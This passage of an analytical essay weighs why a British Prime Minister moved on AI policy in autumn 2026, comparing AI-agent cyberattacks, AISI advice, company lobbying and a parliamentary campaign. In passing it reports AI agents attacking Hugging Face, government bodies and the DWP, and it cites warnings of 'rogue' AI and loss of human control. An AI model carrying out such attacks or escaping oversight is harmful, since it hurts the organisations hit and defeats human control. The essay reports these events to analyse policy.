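The attacks by AI agents best fit the government's change of position in the autumn. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Breese lists attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, with reports still arriving on 1 October. OpenAI later revealed that it had notified more than 100 organisations of attacks or other harmful activity by its AI systems, according to Reletter's *ControlAI*, a listing of the campaign's newsletters. The minister's answer on 16 July shows that one incident did not change policy immediately, but a long series of them may have. In mid-September the government opposed a new power to deal with runaway AI, and in mid-October it was asking Parliament for powers over AI incidents. The peers were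 making much the same arguments in both months, but by October more attacks had been reported.

The campaign could still have contributed by publicising the incidents. ControlAI wrote about them nearly every week, under headlines about rogue AI hitting Wikipedia or Indian organisations, and complained that the companies often did not tell the public about them. Some members presumably learned of them from campaigners. But a minister has officials to report cyberattacks to him, so he did not need ControlAI to hear about them.

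Burnham himself gave AISI's advice as the explanation. That can't be the full explanation, because the institute had said something equally alarming before. In January a peer quoted to ministers its warning that the worst case "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", as Westminster Brief records, and nothing happened. Since then, a new Prime Minister had taken office and the evidence had become stronger. AISI had earlier found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was under five months, and the strongest models released after that were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

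The letter came too late to have produced the policy. It was dated Sunday, and Burnham spoke on Monday. His office had given journalists his remarks about "huge risks" and elected governments before he spoke, the Cyprus Mail reported, and a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme take longer than a day to design. More probably, AISI had been briefing him for some time and wrote the letter so that he could show the public why he was acting. The letter is still good evidence of what he was hearing.

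The company heads plausibly influenced what the government did, although Hassabis's offer at Davos had no visible effect on ministers. That offer was conditional on everybody else stopping, which Hunt saw no sign of. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for a slower pace. In November Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a second essay proposing principles for AI laws. According to IBTimes UK, these included risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, two days before the hearing. Burnham's guardrails on transparency and independent checks are much closer to Amodei's principles than to Sobel's bill.

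The companies had also had years of access. A count by lgonza and a co-author found that Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings about AI with ministers at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while Starmer was still in office. All organisations outside the industry had 28 combined, and ControlAI had none with those ministers. If Burnham was following the companies, he still stopped short of their requests on one point. Amodei was asking for legislation, as thezvi also noted in *AI #197*, but Burnham offered none for frontier developers.

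The DWP attack explains the least, although it was the most dramatic event of that week. By the time the department disclosed it on Saturday 28 November, Burnham had been talking about AI and the G20 for two months and the Budget money had been announced. The attack does explain the reviews of government computers and the amendment about government services, and it surely made the hearing more urgent. The attack followed weeks of technical outages, a Bank of England warning about frontier models, and a National Cyber Security Centre warning that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure within two years. Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

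### Looking for Parliament's influence

Parliamentary pressure could have contributed alongside any of these causes. Finding out whether it did requires working out what evidence it would have left in each government action.

Nothing shows that the campaign led to Narayan's promotion. There is no sign that Burnham or his advisers had been listening to it before Burnham took office in July. Sobel's appeal in PoliticsHome that month was addressed to a Cabinet that already included Narayan. Narayan said only that his seat showed Britain was taking AI seriously. Politico called him the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander" and mentioned his good standing with the technology industry. Either would be reason enough to promote him.

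ControlAI's most direct contact with the centre of government was its briefing of the Prime Minister's office, which it lists among its achievements without giving a date. lgonza and the co-author include the briefing in their account of the campaign up to 5 May 2026. Starmer was still Prime Minister then, so ControlAI briefed his staff, and he had left office by the time policy changed. Some officials will have stayed on, and one of them may have remembered the briefing. But to count as influence, the briefing would need to be connected to a decision, for example by a note from an official or a change in what ministers said soon afterwards. The minister's answer in July repeated the January policy, so evidence of a change in what ministers said, at least, is missing.

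The G20 promise is a better case, because the campaign had already asked for something specific. Stan reported that the letter of 11 September urged Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Within weeks, Burnham told his party conference that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. The Guardian had covered the letter, so Downing Street knew about it. Sobel had been calling for British leadership on a treaty since long before Burnham took office, having made the case in LabourList in December 2025.

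Still, a British Prime Minister could easily have thought of AI as the subject for a 2027 summit without being prompted by a letter. Sunak chose the same subject for a summit in 2023 with no campaign in Parliament behind him. Darren Jones had also asked Burnham that September for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, and the "global code" Burnham promised sounds more like Jones's idea. By 28 September a group of other heads of state had issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which the Future of Life Institute replied in *Statement* (Brakel, 2026).

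Burnham adopted the venue the signatories had suggested and little else. They wanted a prohibition and a "coalition of the willing", but a G20 compact contains no prohibition and needs the agreement of all its members, including the United States and China. An agenda for the presidency drafted before 11 September would help to settle whether the letter had any effect, because if AI was already at the top of it, the letter changed nothing.

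Of the government's actions, the October amendment to the cyber security bill is the one Parliament most likely influenced. Clement-Jones and Lord Tarassenko had tabled amendments about AI emergencies and AISI's powers, and the government had to answer them. The bill was at a stage in the Lords when peers can vote, and the Lords had defeated the government over chatbots in March. Ministers who expect a defeat often propose a milder version of what members want, so there is a plausible way that peers could have brought about the change, which is mostly missing in the other cases. A minister telling peers that the new clause was a response to their amendments would prove the link, but it is unclear whether any minister did. The agent attacks explain just as well why the government wanted the clause. Pressure from peers may explain why it put the clause in that bill, and why it acted in October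 rather than a year later.

The spending shows the least sign of the campaigns' influence. None of their main requests was for spending on cyber defence, and the spending on schools, hospitals and councils looks much more like a response to the autumn's cyberattacks than to anything in ControlAI's statement. Campaigners had not asked for a Cabinet committee either.

Burnham gave the warning itself to the Liaison Committee, where Sobel would normally have a seat as chair of the human rights committee. Burnham had prepared the announcement before he arrived, so the MPs gave him an occasion to make it but weren't the source of the policy. Downing Street attributed his concern to conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI companies "over recent days". That account isn't decisive, because a Prime Minister would naturally prefer to credit scientists than a pressure group. But commentators had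 less reason to leave the campaigns out, and they also gave other explanations. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it had taken the DWP attack and the AISI letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and none of the explanations that The Week collected on 2 December mentioned ControlAI, Sobel's bill or the 70 signatories.

Journalists writing within two days of an event tend to explain it by what happened the week before, and could easily miss slower influences. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July. Some of that growth took place in Parliament, where members had been asking about loss of control for almost a year before he mentioned it to the Liaison Committee. By then, more than 90 MPs and peers had signed a statement calling superintelligence a threat to security, so nobody could easily accuse him of taking up a fringe idea. This may have made the speech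 easier to give, but there is very little evidence that it did, because Prime Ministers don't usually record the criticism they avoided.

Events in 2023 count against this explanation. Sunak quoted the extinction statement that year without any such cover from Parliament, so a Prime Minister can evidently take this step alone. Burnham also relied on advice from the body that Sunak had founded a year before ControlAI briefed its first MP.
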